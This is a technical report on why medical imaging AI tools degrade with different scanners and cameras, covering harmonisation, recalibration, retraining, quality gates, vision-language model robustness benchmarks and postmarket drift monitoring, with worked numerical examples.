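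Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It did not claim that any patient was harmed, and Samsung Medison, which owns the program, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". Either an unusual view of the fetus or a fault in the algorithm could produce such errors.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to detect abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed, but declined to explain every case fully.

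### From reports to rates

Outside readers of incident reports often cannot tell whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. The AI might have contributed to the incident in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to judge.

Reports on medical devices in general have similar weaknesses. Nearly a third of manufacturers' reports could not be shown to be on time, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025). The FDA also lets some companies combine several events in one summary report. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in which 57% of these summaries identified no device or use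 problem. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

Better paperwork would not solve the main problem, which is that some failures are much easier to notice than others. The number of reports depends on several steps:

reports = failures × share noticed × share linked to the device × share reported.

In this invented example, two failures are equally common.

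| | X-ray arm jams | Dim picture leads to a false "healthy" result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 100% | 10% |
| Linked to the device | 100% | 10% |
| Reported | 20% | 20% |
| Reports | 200 | 2 |

Someone who counted these reports would conclude that 99% of the failures were mechanical. The Macquarie study could therefore have found 203 failures to capture data and only 15 faulty recordings even if faulty recordings were more common. New reporting channels have the same limitation. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes one that lets healthcare providers report AI-related risks, but they can report only what they have noticed.

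One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists. The ultrasound death shows that a user's presets can hide a serious heart problem, and the seven overdoses show that one wrong curve can affect a series of patients. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times people used the device, which MAUDE does not record, and finding the errors that nobody noticed. The programme in India that used Google's eye-screening software could estimate its error rates because doctors graded a random sample of its images, including ones the software had classified as healthy.

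## Can training, image correction or recalibration remove the dependence on the device?

No single remedy removes the dependence on the device. Most help only with recordings that are unfamiliar to the model, and few help when a recording has lost information or is wrong but looks normal. Some remedies change the recording, some change the model, and some change only the threshold.

### Controlling the recording

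A standard acquisition protocol fixes choices such as slice thickness, reconstruction kernel, lighting and positioning, so that new recordings resemble the ones the model learned from. It can also preserve information that software could not recover later. In the Punjab study, for example, dark rooms and better seating helped make far more images gradable with the same camera. But a protocol controls only the factors it specifies. Grampian's mammography machines were all the same model, and a software upgrade still made the AI's recall rate jump.

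Scanning a phantom, an object of known composition that takes the place of a patient, can catch some changes of this kind. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* (Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI nodule detector on scans of a chest phantom with artificial nodules 3 to 12 mm wide, taken at six combinations of tube current and voltage. The nodules stay the same, so any change in the detector's output comes from the scanner, its settings or the software. A hospital could repeat such a test after every upgrade. It would check the scanner as well as the software, while the stored reference file described earlier checks only the software.

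Phantoms give only a coarse measure of a detector's sensitivity, though. *Effects of tube voltage, radiation dose and adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction strength* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2024) used a phantom with 12 spherical nodules. If a detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would find about one fewer nodule on average (9.6 instead of 10.8). Scanning the phantom five times with each protocol averaged out random noise but added no new nodules. Real tumours also have irregular shapes, so a detector can pass on the phantom and still do worse on patients.

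### Training on more devices

The model described earlier scores a lesion by its shape and colour, which always agree on the training cameras. If the developer adds images from a camera that changes the colour but not the shape, relying on colour causes mistakes, so training shifts the model towards shape. The new images contain no information about a third camera that distorts shape.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) tested this remedy and several others in one experiment. They trained five common networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on each of three public collections of 485 to 705 retinal photographs. The average AUROC was 0.913 on new images from the collection used for training but 0.702 on images from the other two. The collections differ in patients, cropping and labelling as well as in cameras, so the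 device alone does not explain the drop.

Networks trained on two collections and tested on the third scored 0.695, no better than networks trained on one. The pooled networks beat the worse of the two single-collection networks by 0.034 but fell short of the better one by 0.048. Pooling therefore offers some protection to a developer who can't tell which collection resembles the new clinic. It may also have created a shortcut, because 56% of the images in one collection showed glaucoma and 26% in another, so a network could predict glaucoma partly by recognising which collection an image came from.

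Two collections are very few, but training on a wider range of images may not be enough either. Kheiron trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, and Mia's preset threshold still failed in Grampian.

Training on images from several devices helps more when developers have scans of the same tissue from each device. In the pathology study described earlier, Henriksen and colleagues penalized the final model during training when it treated such scans differently. This made its predictions more consistent than only making the features alike did. The method requires a laboratory to scan many slides again. Repeating the image in this way is impossible for most X-rays because each extra one exposes the patient to more radiation.

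### Simulating the differences

Augmentation is a less expensive method that randomly changes the brightness, colour, noise or sharpness of each image during training without changing its diagnosis, so the model cannot rely on one exact shade.

Rahman and colleagues multiplied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and shifted the hue slightly. The AUROC on unfamiliar collections rose from 0.702 to 0.754, and the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar images shrank by about a quarter. But at the original thresholds, specificity rose and sensitivity fell, so a clinic that installed the improved network without checking its threshold could miss more glaucoma than before.

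The simulated changes also have to resemble the real ones, as the blood-cell study showed. If colour is a sign of disease, augmentation can train the model to ignore it. Jaundice turns the white of the eye yellow, so a model that has learned to treat white and yellow eyes alike will miss the jaundice. Training on blurred images can teach a model to rely on larger signs of disease that survive blur, but it can't help the model find a microaneurysm that the blur has erased.

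### Making images and measurements match

Harmonisation changes the recordings themselves, so that those from different devices have similar statistics. A simple version shifts and scales every pixel:

corrected value = (value − image average) / image spread × reference spread + reference average.

One way to correct an image is to rescale its brightness to match the average and standard deviation of the training images. If a camera's image has an average brightness of 90 and a standard deviation of 20, and the training images averaged 120 with a standard deviation of 30, a pixel at 70 becomes (70 − 90) / 20 × 30 + 120 = 90. Rahman and colleagues compared four corrections, and one of this kind did best.

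| Correction | What it does | AUROC on unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.702 |
| Gray-world | Gives red, green and blue the same average | 0.696 |
| CLAHE | Raises contrast in small areas | 0.712 |
| Ben Graham | Subtracts a blurred copy of the picture | 0.733 |
| LAB reference | Shifts and scales lightness and colour to match the training images | 0.755 |

The best correction helped almost exactly as much as augmentation did, again with higher specificity and lower sensitivity. None of the corrections helped on a fourth collection, G1020, where the AUROC stayed near 0.5. Networks trained on G1020 itself also scored close to chance (0.523). Its labels hardly matched the shape of the optic nerve, which glaucoma normally changes, so the problem may have been the labels rather than the images.

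In pathology, this approach is a form of stain normalisation. The Reinhard method, for example, matches the average and spread of a slide's colours to those of a reference slide. But disease also changes the average colour. A slide packed with tumour cells has more blue-purple nuclei than a healthy one, so giving both the same average colour makes the tumour's nuclei paler. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) measures whether each correction improves specificity at a hospital. To guard against harm from the correction, it also requires that the model still separate malignant slides from the rest about as well as before.

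Researchers often harmonise measurements instead of pixels, for example the thickness of a brain region on MRI. The leading method, according to *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026), is ComBat. It assumes that each measurement *y* has the form

*y* = α + *X*β + γ + δε.

Here α is the overall average, *X*β is the expected effect of known traits such as age and sex, and ε is the person's remaining difference from average. The scanner adds a shift, γ, and multiplies the remaining difference by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities from groups of people scanned on each machine, then removes the scanner's part:

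corrected *y* = (*y* − α − *X*β − γ) / δ + α + *X*β.

If people of a patient's age and sex average 3.0, and the scanner adds 0.4 and doubles the spread, ComBat corrects a reading of 4.2 to (4.2 − 3.0 − 0.4) / 2 + 3.0 = 3.4. With few people per scanner, the estimates of the scanner's shift (γ) and spread (δ) are unreliable, so ComBat stabilizes them by pooling information across many measurements. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) cites recommended minimums of 20 to 30 people per site.

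ComBat corrects measurements wrongly when one scanner was used for more of the diseased patients. For example, two identical scanners might take a measurement that averages 0 in healthy people and −1 in diseased people.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and diseased people | 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 |
| Average before correction | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Healthy average after correction | −0.4 | 0.4 |
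| Diseased average after correction | −1.4 | −0.6 |

If ComBat is run without disease labels, it treats the 0.8 difference between the scanners' averages as a scanner effect and removes it by lowering every reading from A by 0.4 and raising every reading from B by 0.4. Among all 200 people, the gap between diseased and healthy then shrinks from 1 to 0.36, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

*TRAECR* (2025), which describes software for preparing brain scans, recommends adding the diagnosis to *X* to prevent this. That works in research, but a diagnostic tool is used before the patient's diagnosis is known. The other option is to estimate the scanner's effect from healthy people only and apply the correction to everyone, as *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* suggests. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) explains that including even some patients with abnormal values in the reference group can bias the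 correction. If every diseased person was scanned on one machine and every healthy person on another, no method could separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the scanner.

Correcting averages also does not remove other differences between scanners, so it may recover only part of the lost accuracy, as in the blood-cell study.

### Resetting the threshold

Local recalibration uses local cases with known diagnoses to adjust the decision threshold, without changing the image or the model. It solved most of the problem with Mia's recall rate in Scotland. Guan and colleagues explain that such corrections work as long as the model still ranks patients reliably.

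In the glaucoma experiment, the ranking of images had deteriorated, and recalibration mostly replaced false positives with missed cases. Rahman and colleagues reset each threshold on 10% of the new collection and tested it on the rest. Specificity rose from 50.6% to 67.0%, but sensitivity fell from 72.6% to 60.9%. The average of the two improved by only 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Using 30% of the images made little difference, so a shortage of local cases was not the main obstacle.

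A shortage of local cancer cases can matter when the target is strict. If a hospital sets the threshold to catch 90% of 20 local cancers, the true sensitivity will typically be about 7 percentage points above or below 90%. With 200 cancers, the number Kheiron received in Scotland, the typical error is about 2 points.

Some methods work without diagnoses by matching the distribution of the new clinic's scores to the old clinic's. Guan and colleagues describe one that preserved performance in breast cancer detection. It would correct the scores from the darker camera in the first section, which lowered all scores equally. But it assumes that both clinics have the same mix of patients. In that section's screening example, the tool should flag 260 people instead of 180 when the disease is twice as common, but matching the old scores would keep the number near 180.

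Thresholds also need resetting more than once, as the London mammography trial showed. *RAISE* (2023) recommends regular audits with human approval and notes that regulations in some places rule out fully automatic recalibration.

### Retraining on local data

If a model no longer ranks cases reliably, a developer can continue training it on labelled local images. This takes fewer images than training from scratch, because the model starts from what it has already learned. In *Multicenter automatic detection of invasive carcinoma on breast whole slide images* (2023), adapting a model to a new centre took almost ten times less data than training it at the original centre. Retraining can also help a model use the evidence that a poor camera still records, but it can't recover what the camera failed to record.

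How developers retrain a model affects how well it works after the next change. Updating all the weights in a large model often takes a lot of computation, so a popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves them fixed and trains a small addition. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights, which has a million entries, LoRA trains a 1,000 × 16 table and a 16 × 1,000 table, which have 32,000 entries between them, and adds their product to the original.

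In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained two models that outline organs and lesions, then tested them on artificially damaged images. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the correct outline by the total area the two covered. The score fell by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full retraining. Most of the difference came from one of the two models, so the result supports testing LoRA on damaged images but doesn't justify avoiding it everywhere.

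*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) found that retraining with LoRA improved results on some tasks and worsened them on another. The team retrained a model on a tenth of the clean training images for each task and compared it with CLIP, a general image model, on damaged images. The retrained model made about 30% fewer errors than CLIP on blood cells, though it was still wrong more than half the time, and about 34% more errors on retinal photographs. The paper's discussion describes the retrained model as more robust on retinal photographs too, but the results contradict this.

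### AI that cleans the image first

Hospitals increasingly use a separate AI model to remove noise from scans or sharpen them, which appeals to hospitals with old scanners. In June 2026, the FDA cleared Subtle Medical's SubtleHD for CT, and the company promotes it as a way to improve images across scanners of different generations, according to Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (2026). A diagnostic tool might then receive more uniform images, but it would also depend on the enhancement model. An update to that model could shift the diagnostic tool's scores, just as the upgrade to the mammography machines did.

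No enhancement software can reliably restore information that the scanner didn't record. If the scanner records too little, the same anatomy with and without a lesion can produce exactly the same measurements, and the software then has to produce the same picture for both. If the true images differ by an amount *d* at the lesion, that picture must be wrong by at least *d*/2 in one of the two cases. It can leave out a real lesion, invent one or show something in between. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) develops methods to estimate the size of these unavoidable errors.

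*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. The team, who work at the FDA but wrote in a personal capacity, added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI scan. They then reconstructed the scan as if the scanner had taken only a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. The lesion was visible with a quarter of the measurements but disappeared with an eighth, from both the conventional image and the AI's. At an eighth, the conventional image looked obviously poor, while the AI's looked good enough for a diagnosis.

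Delfino and colleagues also describe a study of cancer that had spread to the liver. Radiologists found 159 of 161 lesions on standard CT scans but only 136 on lower-dose scans that AI had reconstructed, even though they rated the AI images higher for quality. The study changed the dose and the software together, so their effects can't be separated.

A diagnostic model may react differently than these human readers did. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) notes that an image's plausibility can depend on whether a human or an algorithm uses it. An enhancer might remove a texture that distracts radiologists but that a model relies on, or it might make a noisy scan more like the model's training images and improve the result.

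The few direct tests are fairly reassuring. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) found that diagnostic models performed about as well on reconstructed images even when added noise had clearly reduced the images' quality. In *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS*, 40 patients each had two CT scans, one at an eighth of the other's dose, and both scans were reconstructed with AI. Detection software found 72.1% of nodules at the higher dose and 67.4% at the lower. The difference could be due to chance, but with only 40 patients the study could also have missed a real loss. The study didn't run the software on images without AI reconstruction, so it doesn't measure how much the reconstruction helped.

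Results also vary by type of lesion. In *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, Chen, Liu and Yang tested seven noise-removal models. Solid lung nodules were placed in the correct risk category more often, but the models introduced errors into the measurements of hazier nodules. Noise removal doesn't correct movement either. In a study of fetal heart scans described in *Unlocking the potential of prenatal MRI*, the higher contrast sometimes made the streaks from movement easier to see.

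### Do larger, general models solve the problem?

Vision-language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, are trained on very large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a medical image. Their training data presumably include many poor pictures, so low-quality images might affect them less than a network trained on one hospital's scans.

In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 such models on 24,894 multiple-choice questions. They damaged the images in 18 ways, including blur, noise and movement, at two levels of severity set by radiologists. On average, the models answered 36.6% of questions about damaged images correctly, 3.0 percentage points less than with the originals. GPT-5 scored 64.5%, a drop of 3.5 points.

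Model size made little difference to how much scores dropped on damaged images. The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 lost 3.8 points, and the 38-billion-parameter version lost 4.0. Commercial models lost 3.2 points on average, and specialised medical models lost 2.8. The best models on clean images were still the best on damaged ones, mainly because they started with higher scores.

Liu and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident, and more so as the images got worse. They measured confidence by asking each question ten times. A model that gives the same answer all ten times counts as fully confident. If it does so on every question and is right on half of them, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 50 percentage points. This is a rough measure of confidence, but a user might check a doubtful result the same way, by asking again.

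Results on other benchmarks are very different, even for the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.9 points in MedQ-Deg, but it lost 36.1 points from a starting score of 67.0% in the test by Cui and colleagues. Both tests took questions from the same public collection, and MedQ-Deg also used two others. Cui and colleagues used only 500 questions and set the level of image damage by a mathematical measure of similarity, whereas radiologists for MedQ-Deg chose levels at which a diagnosis was still possible. The medical model MedGemma lost only 3.1 points on Cui and colleagues' questions. But when Cui and colleagues trained it with LoRA to mark the location of a finding, image damage cut its success rate from 65.4% to 22.3%.

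| Test | Models | Effect of damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 40 models | −3.0 points on average |
| Cui and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36.1 points |
| Cui and colleagues | MedGemma | −3.1 points |

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested older vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mild damage to the images lowered accuracy by 3.3% for brain MRI, 9.1% for cross-sectional scans of the retina and 10.5% for chest X-rays, relative to accuracies of only 60% to 65% on the originals. When the damage made diagnosis impossible, the models flagged the poor quality in fewer than a fifth of cases. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the request. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely,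 but only 5.1% when it had to answer in a fixed format, which hospital software would usually require.

Newer models can score higher overall and still lose as much accuracy when images are damaged. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 answered far more questions about damaged images correctly than the older GPT-4o, which scored 47.5%, but damage lowered their scores by about the same amount (3.5 points for GPT-5 and 3.2 for GPT-4o). GPT-5.1 lost 5.9 points. The most recent general models in these benchmarks date from around the time of GPT-5.1, so current ones may do better. But higher scores would not show that scale can make up for a bad device. The radiologists for MedQ-Deg removed every image in which damage had destroyed the evidence needed for the answer, so its scores measure only how well models use the evidence that remains.

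## Can the tool recognise bad input, and what does refusing it cost?

Software can look for bad input by checking each recording as it arrives, or by comparing a clinic's recent recordings with older ones. Checking each recording can catch a blurred photograph, but is much less likely to catch a camera that has started to make every picture slightly darker, because each picture may still look ordinary on its own.

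### Checking one recording

A quality gate is often a second classifier. People label recordings as usable or unusable, and a network learns to imitate their judgement, including how strict they were. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two quality controllers rated each retinal photograph, and the researchers counted it as ungradable if they disagreed. If each controller rejects 10 of 100 photographs and six of those are the same, this rule rejects 14, while a rule that required both controllers to reject a photograph would reject six.

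The right standard for image quality also depends on the diagnosis. Brant and colleagues report that the doctors who checked ARDA's pictures from India found 596 of 4,537 ungradable for retinopathy but 822 ungradable for macular oedema. A single quality threshold for both would have to reject some pictures that were gradable for retinopathy or accept some that were ungradable for oedema.

Published figures for a gate can be confusing. Duggal and colleagues call AI-3's 100% sensitivity for picture quality excellent, and report a specificity of 8%. They treat a usable picture as the positive result, so the gate accepted all the usable eyes but rejected only 4 of the 50 unusable ones. A gate that accepted everything would also have a sensitivity of 100%.

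An out-of-distribution detector needs no examples of bad input, because it measures how far an input is from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is in units of standard deviations. If a feature averaged 10 in the training images with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 17 is 3.5 standard deviations away. With several features, the distance also reflects how they usually vary together. A height of 190 cm is unremarkable, and so is a weight of 45 kg, but an adult with both is unusual. The developer sets a maximum distance, for example one that 95% of known good images fall within, and the software rejects anything beyond it.

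These detectors are less reliable when the subject is the same and only the recording differs. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that advanced methods tend to fail in this situation. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods on 14 datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy and MRI, and concluded that the best methods for ordinary photographs are probably not the best for medical images. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) split CT scans by scanner settings and found that detectors designed for image classifiers can fail with models that predict how long cancer patients will survive.

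### Why a model can be confident about a blank image

A developer can also reject a recording if the diagnostic model gives no answer a high probability. This needs no extra model, but it fails if the diagnostic model is confident about images that show nothing.

Some pathology models, for example, compare an image with two phrases, one describing a tumour and one describing normal tissue. The model calculates the image's similarity to each phrase, *t* and *n*, multiplies both by a constant *c*, and converts the results into a probability:

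P(tumour) = e^(*ct*) / (e^(*ct*) + e^(*cn*)).

Suppose *c* is 100. A clear picture of a tumour might have similarities of 0.35 to "tumour" and 0.31 to "normal", which gives a 98% probability of a tumour. A blank image might have similarities of 0.05 and 0.01, which also gives 98%, because only the difference between the two affects the result. The probabilities for "tumour" and "normal" have to add up to 1, and there is no option for "unreadable".

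Giving models a way to decline helps some but not others. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify mammograms using BI-RADS, the 0-to-6 scale on which radiologists record their assessments. The options included "none of the above". In some tests, the team replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image, or left it out, so the right answer was "none of the above".

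| Model | Declined with a real mammogram | Declined without one |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63% | 92% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 91% |

MedGemma chose a category every time, with an average stated confidence of about 95%. Qwen2-VL's 92% refusal rate is weak evidence that it recognised the missing mammogram, because it also declined to assess most of the real ones. InternVL3 responded most clearly to the missing mammogram, but neither it nor the other three models beat the 59.4% accuracy that comes from always choosing the most common category. All four are small, freely available models, so the results don't show how the products that clinics buy would behave.

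Stated confidence is also a poor guide to errors on real brain scans. In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), MedGemma missed more than half of the tumours, yet its confidence averaged 0.95 both on scans with a tumour and on scans without one. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), the most accurate model also had the highest average confidence when it was wrong, at 0.968. So a clinic can't assume that a more accurate model's confidence will be better at flagging its errors.

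Training can help a model's confidence match its accuracy. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method that left MedGemma with high confidence on a set of questions where it got 81% right and low confidence on a set where it got 23% right. On the harder set, though, its confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. The paper also shows that a model can give a convincing answer with no basis. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL a black image, it described a round, bright area and diagnosed an enlarged lymph node.

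### What a refusal costs

Suppose a gate rejects the recordings of 20% of diseased patients, and the diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 95% on the rest. The model flags 0.8 × 95% = 76% of all diseased patients. If the clinic refers everyone whose recording the gate rejects, and everyone attends, the 20% with rejected recordings also reach care, for a total of 96%. If the clinic sends those patients home and nobody examines them again, the total stays at 76%.

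More generally,

share reaching care = (1 − *r*) × *s* + *r* × *a*,

where *r* is the share of diseased patients whose recordings the gate rejects, *s* is the sensitivity on the rest, and *a* is the share of rejected patients who get another examination. If half of them do, the total is 86%.

Rejecting recordings also burdens healthy patients. In an example with 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The gate rejects recordings from 20% of both diseased and healthy patients, and the model's specificity is 90%. Without the gate, the model would also analyse the poor recordings and detect half of the disease cases among them, with the same specificity.

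| | Diseased patients referred (of 100) | Healthy patients referred (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, rejected patients referred | 96 | 252 |
| Gate, rejected patients sent home | 76 | 72 |
| No gate | 86 | 90 |

Sending people home when the gate rejects their recordings finds less disease than having no gate, because even a poor recording sometimes shows disease. Referring them all finds the most disease, but 180 of the 252 healthy people referred are sent only because their recording was bad. Specialists had to handle these extra referrals in India and Thailand, where Google's software rejected about a fifth of the pictures.

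Retaking rejected pictures avoids many unnecessary referrals and misses few additional patients with disease. If half of the patients whose pictures were rejected get a usable second one, the number of healthy people referred because of bad pictures falls from 180 to 90. The share of diseased patients who reach care also falls, from 96% to 95.5%, because the model misses a few of those with new pictures.

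Both clinics with a gate could truthfully report a sensitivity of 95%, although one finds 96 of the 100 diseased patients and the other finds 76. The gate also raises the reported sensitivity from 86% to 95% by removing the difficult recordings, without improving the model. A vendor could raise the figure further with a stricter gate.

Studies often report accuracy only for patients with gradable pictures. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, for example, evaluated an offline tool this way at an outpatient department in Liberia. That figure is useful, but a clinic also needs to know how many patients the tool rejected and what happened to them. Counting every rejected diseased patient as missed, as in the earlier calculation for ARDA, gives 76% here, which is too low for a programme that refers all rejected patients.

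Older people are more likely to have their images rejected, as the results from India showed, probably in part because cataracts cloud the picture. The disease itself can also lead to rejection, because advanced retinopathy sometimes causes bleeding inside the eye that obscures the retina.

Of the pictures taken in India that doctors could grade, ARDA rejected about 9% of those with advanced disease and at least 9% overall, so advanced disease made little difference to whether it rejected a picture. But nobody knows how common advanced disease was among the 596 pictures that the doctors couldn't grade either. A study would have to examine those patients in another way to find out.

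### Noticing that a clinic's recordings have changed

To find a change that affects a whole clinic, software can use a two-sample test to compare two groups of recordings, such as the images from a product's original trial and last month's images from the clinic. The test doesn't require the patients' diagnoses. It estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both groups came from the same source.

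Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, ran an early test of this idea on 130,486 retinal photographs from hospitals in California. They simulated changes by selecting particular kinds of photograph for the "new" group, and compared three tests.

The most successful method for detecting a change in the images trains a network to tell old images from new ones, then tests the network on images it has not seen. If the two groups are alike, the network can only guess. With 100 test images, half from each group, guessing gets 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 59 would suggest a real change.

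Using more images lets the test detect smaller changes. If a subtle change lets the network identify 55% of images correctly, the network has about a 24% chance of reaching the pass mark of 59 with 100 test images, and about a 93% chance of reaching the pass mark of 527 with 1,000.

The table shows how many images the test needed from each group for three of the simulated changes, including those for training the network. The last column shows the sensitivity of the team's own diagnostic model for retinopathy that needs referral, which was 66% across all the pictures. (The model was for demonstration, not for use in a clinic.)

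| New group contains only | Images needed from each group | Diagnostic model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable pictures | About 150 | Not measurable |
| Readable pictures of the lowest quality | 1,000 | 66% |
| Women | Over 30,000 | 66% |

A clinic that takes 25 pictures a day would collect 150 in six working days and 1,000 in 40. It would need 1,200 working days, or almost five years, to collect 30,000. Even with that many pictures for training, the test detected the change in patients' sex only 79% of the time.

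Real changes are often weaker than these. When Koch and colleagues increased the share of low-quality pictures instead of using only low-quality ones, the tests detected the change less often. A change that affects one machine is easy to miss if a hospital combines the data from all its machines. If five machines each handle the same number of patients and flag 10% of them, and one machine's rate jumps to 30%, the overall rate rises only to 14%.

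Records therefore need to include the device and its settings. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, warns that a stable average can hide drift in particular groups of patients. It can also hide drift on particular devices. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that reports each model's performance and calibration by acquisition protocol as well as by age, sex, and race or ethnicity.

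Koch and colleagues' other two tests were less sensitive overall. One compares how similar images are within each group with how similar they are between groups. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, it detected the fall in quality only 42% of the time, while the network-based test always detected it. This method used smaller images, but the network-based test still succeeded 98% of the time with images of that size, so image size does not explain most of the difference.

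The last test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the diagnostic model's old and new outputs instead of the images. It finds the score below which the shares of old and new outputs differ most. If 70% of old scores are below 0.3 but 85% of new ones are, the gap at that score is 15 percentage points. The test is easier to set up because it doesn't require training a network on the clinic's images. But if a new camera changes the images without changing the scores, the test won't detect the change.

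### A changed image is not necessarily a worse one

In a simulation by Koch and colleagues, a drop in image quality was easy to detect with 1,000 images but barely changed the diagnostic model's performance. Sensitivity stayed at 66%, and specificity fell from 98% to 97%. A similar test also detected a shift to patients with other eye diseases, in whom sensitivity was higher, at 82%. The team cautions that an alarm should prompt an investigation, since a shift does not necessarily reduce performance.

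*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives an even clearer example. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, which compares images with phrases as described above, on small patches of tissue, half of which contained tumour. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same make of scanner, and the new images came from two hospitals with other scanners. The table compares the new images with the reference set.

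| | Hamamatsu scanner | Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with normal variation | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The Philips images were more unusual by this measure of distance, yet the model did slightly better on them. Two other measures were about 25 times their normal values for both scanners, so they could not distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one. An out-of-distribution filter based on these distances might have rejected usable Philips images. The hospitals also differed in staining, so the scanners may not explain all of the change.

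The model's outputs gave a better indication. The confidence index is the average of

2 × |*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the probability of tumour. It is 0.8 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.06 for a probability of 0.47. On Hamamatsu images, the probabilities moved towards 0.5, and the index and the AUROC both fell. On Philips images, both rose.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Guan and Zhou divided each hospital's images into 20 batches of 5,000, and all 20 gave similar results. But batches from one hospital share its scanner and staining, so the study effectively compares two cases. The index also fails to detect when a model becomes confidently wrong, as most of the blood-cell models did on unfamiliar images.

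The index can even rise when a tool starts missing patients. Suppose a tool gives a score of 0.8 to each of 100 diseased patients and 0.2 to each of 900 healthy ones. Its index is 0.6. A camera that produces darker images then lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.05. The index rises to 0.85 and the AUROC stays perfect, but no diseased patient scores above the threshold of 0.5 any more. Counting flagged patients would reveal the problem, because the count would drop from 100 to zero.

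A control chart is a standard way to follow such a count. The clinic plots the share of patients flagged each week and investigates if the share leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the range has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change. Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of 500 patients a week, and a software update raises this to 12%.

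| Normal range | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3% to 12.7% | About 22 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| 6% to 14% | About 7 years | About 12 weeks |

The chart can't show whether the patients or the camera changed.

### Waiting for the true diagnosis

A clinic can confirm that a tool has become less accurate only by comparing its results with true diagnoses, many of which arrive late. Specialists may examine flagged patients within weeks, so the clinic soon learns how many of the flags were wrong. Patients whom the tool clears may have no further test until next year's screening, so missed cases, the errors that matter most, take the longest to discover.

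*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how this delay can prevent a monitor from detecting a decline in performance. In the simulation, the share of flagged people who had the condition fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that worked without diagnoses gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate access to the diagnoses raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When diagnoses took months to years, which the paper considers realistic for mental health, it raised no alarm during the simulation. At 300 new cases a day, the tool would assess about 9,000 people before the first diagnosis arrived, even with a delay of only one month.

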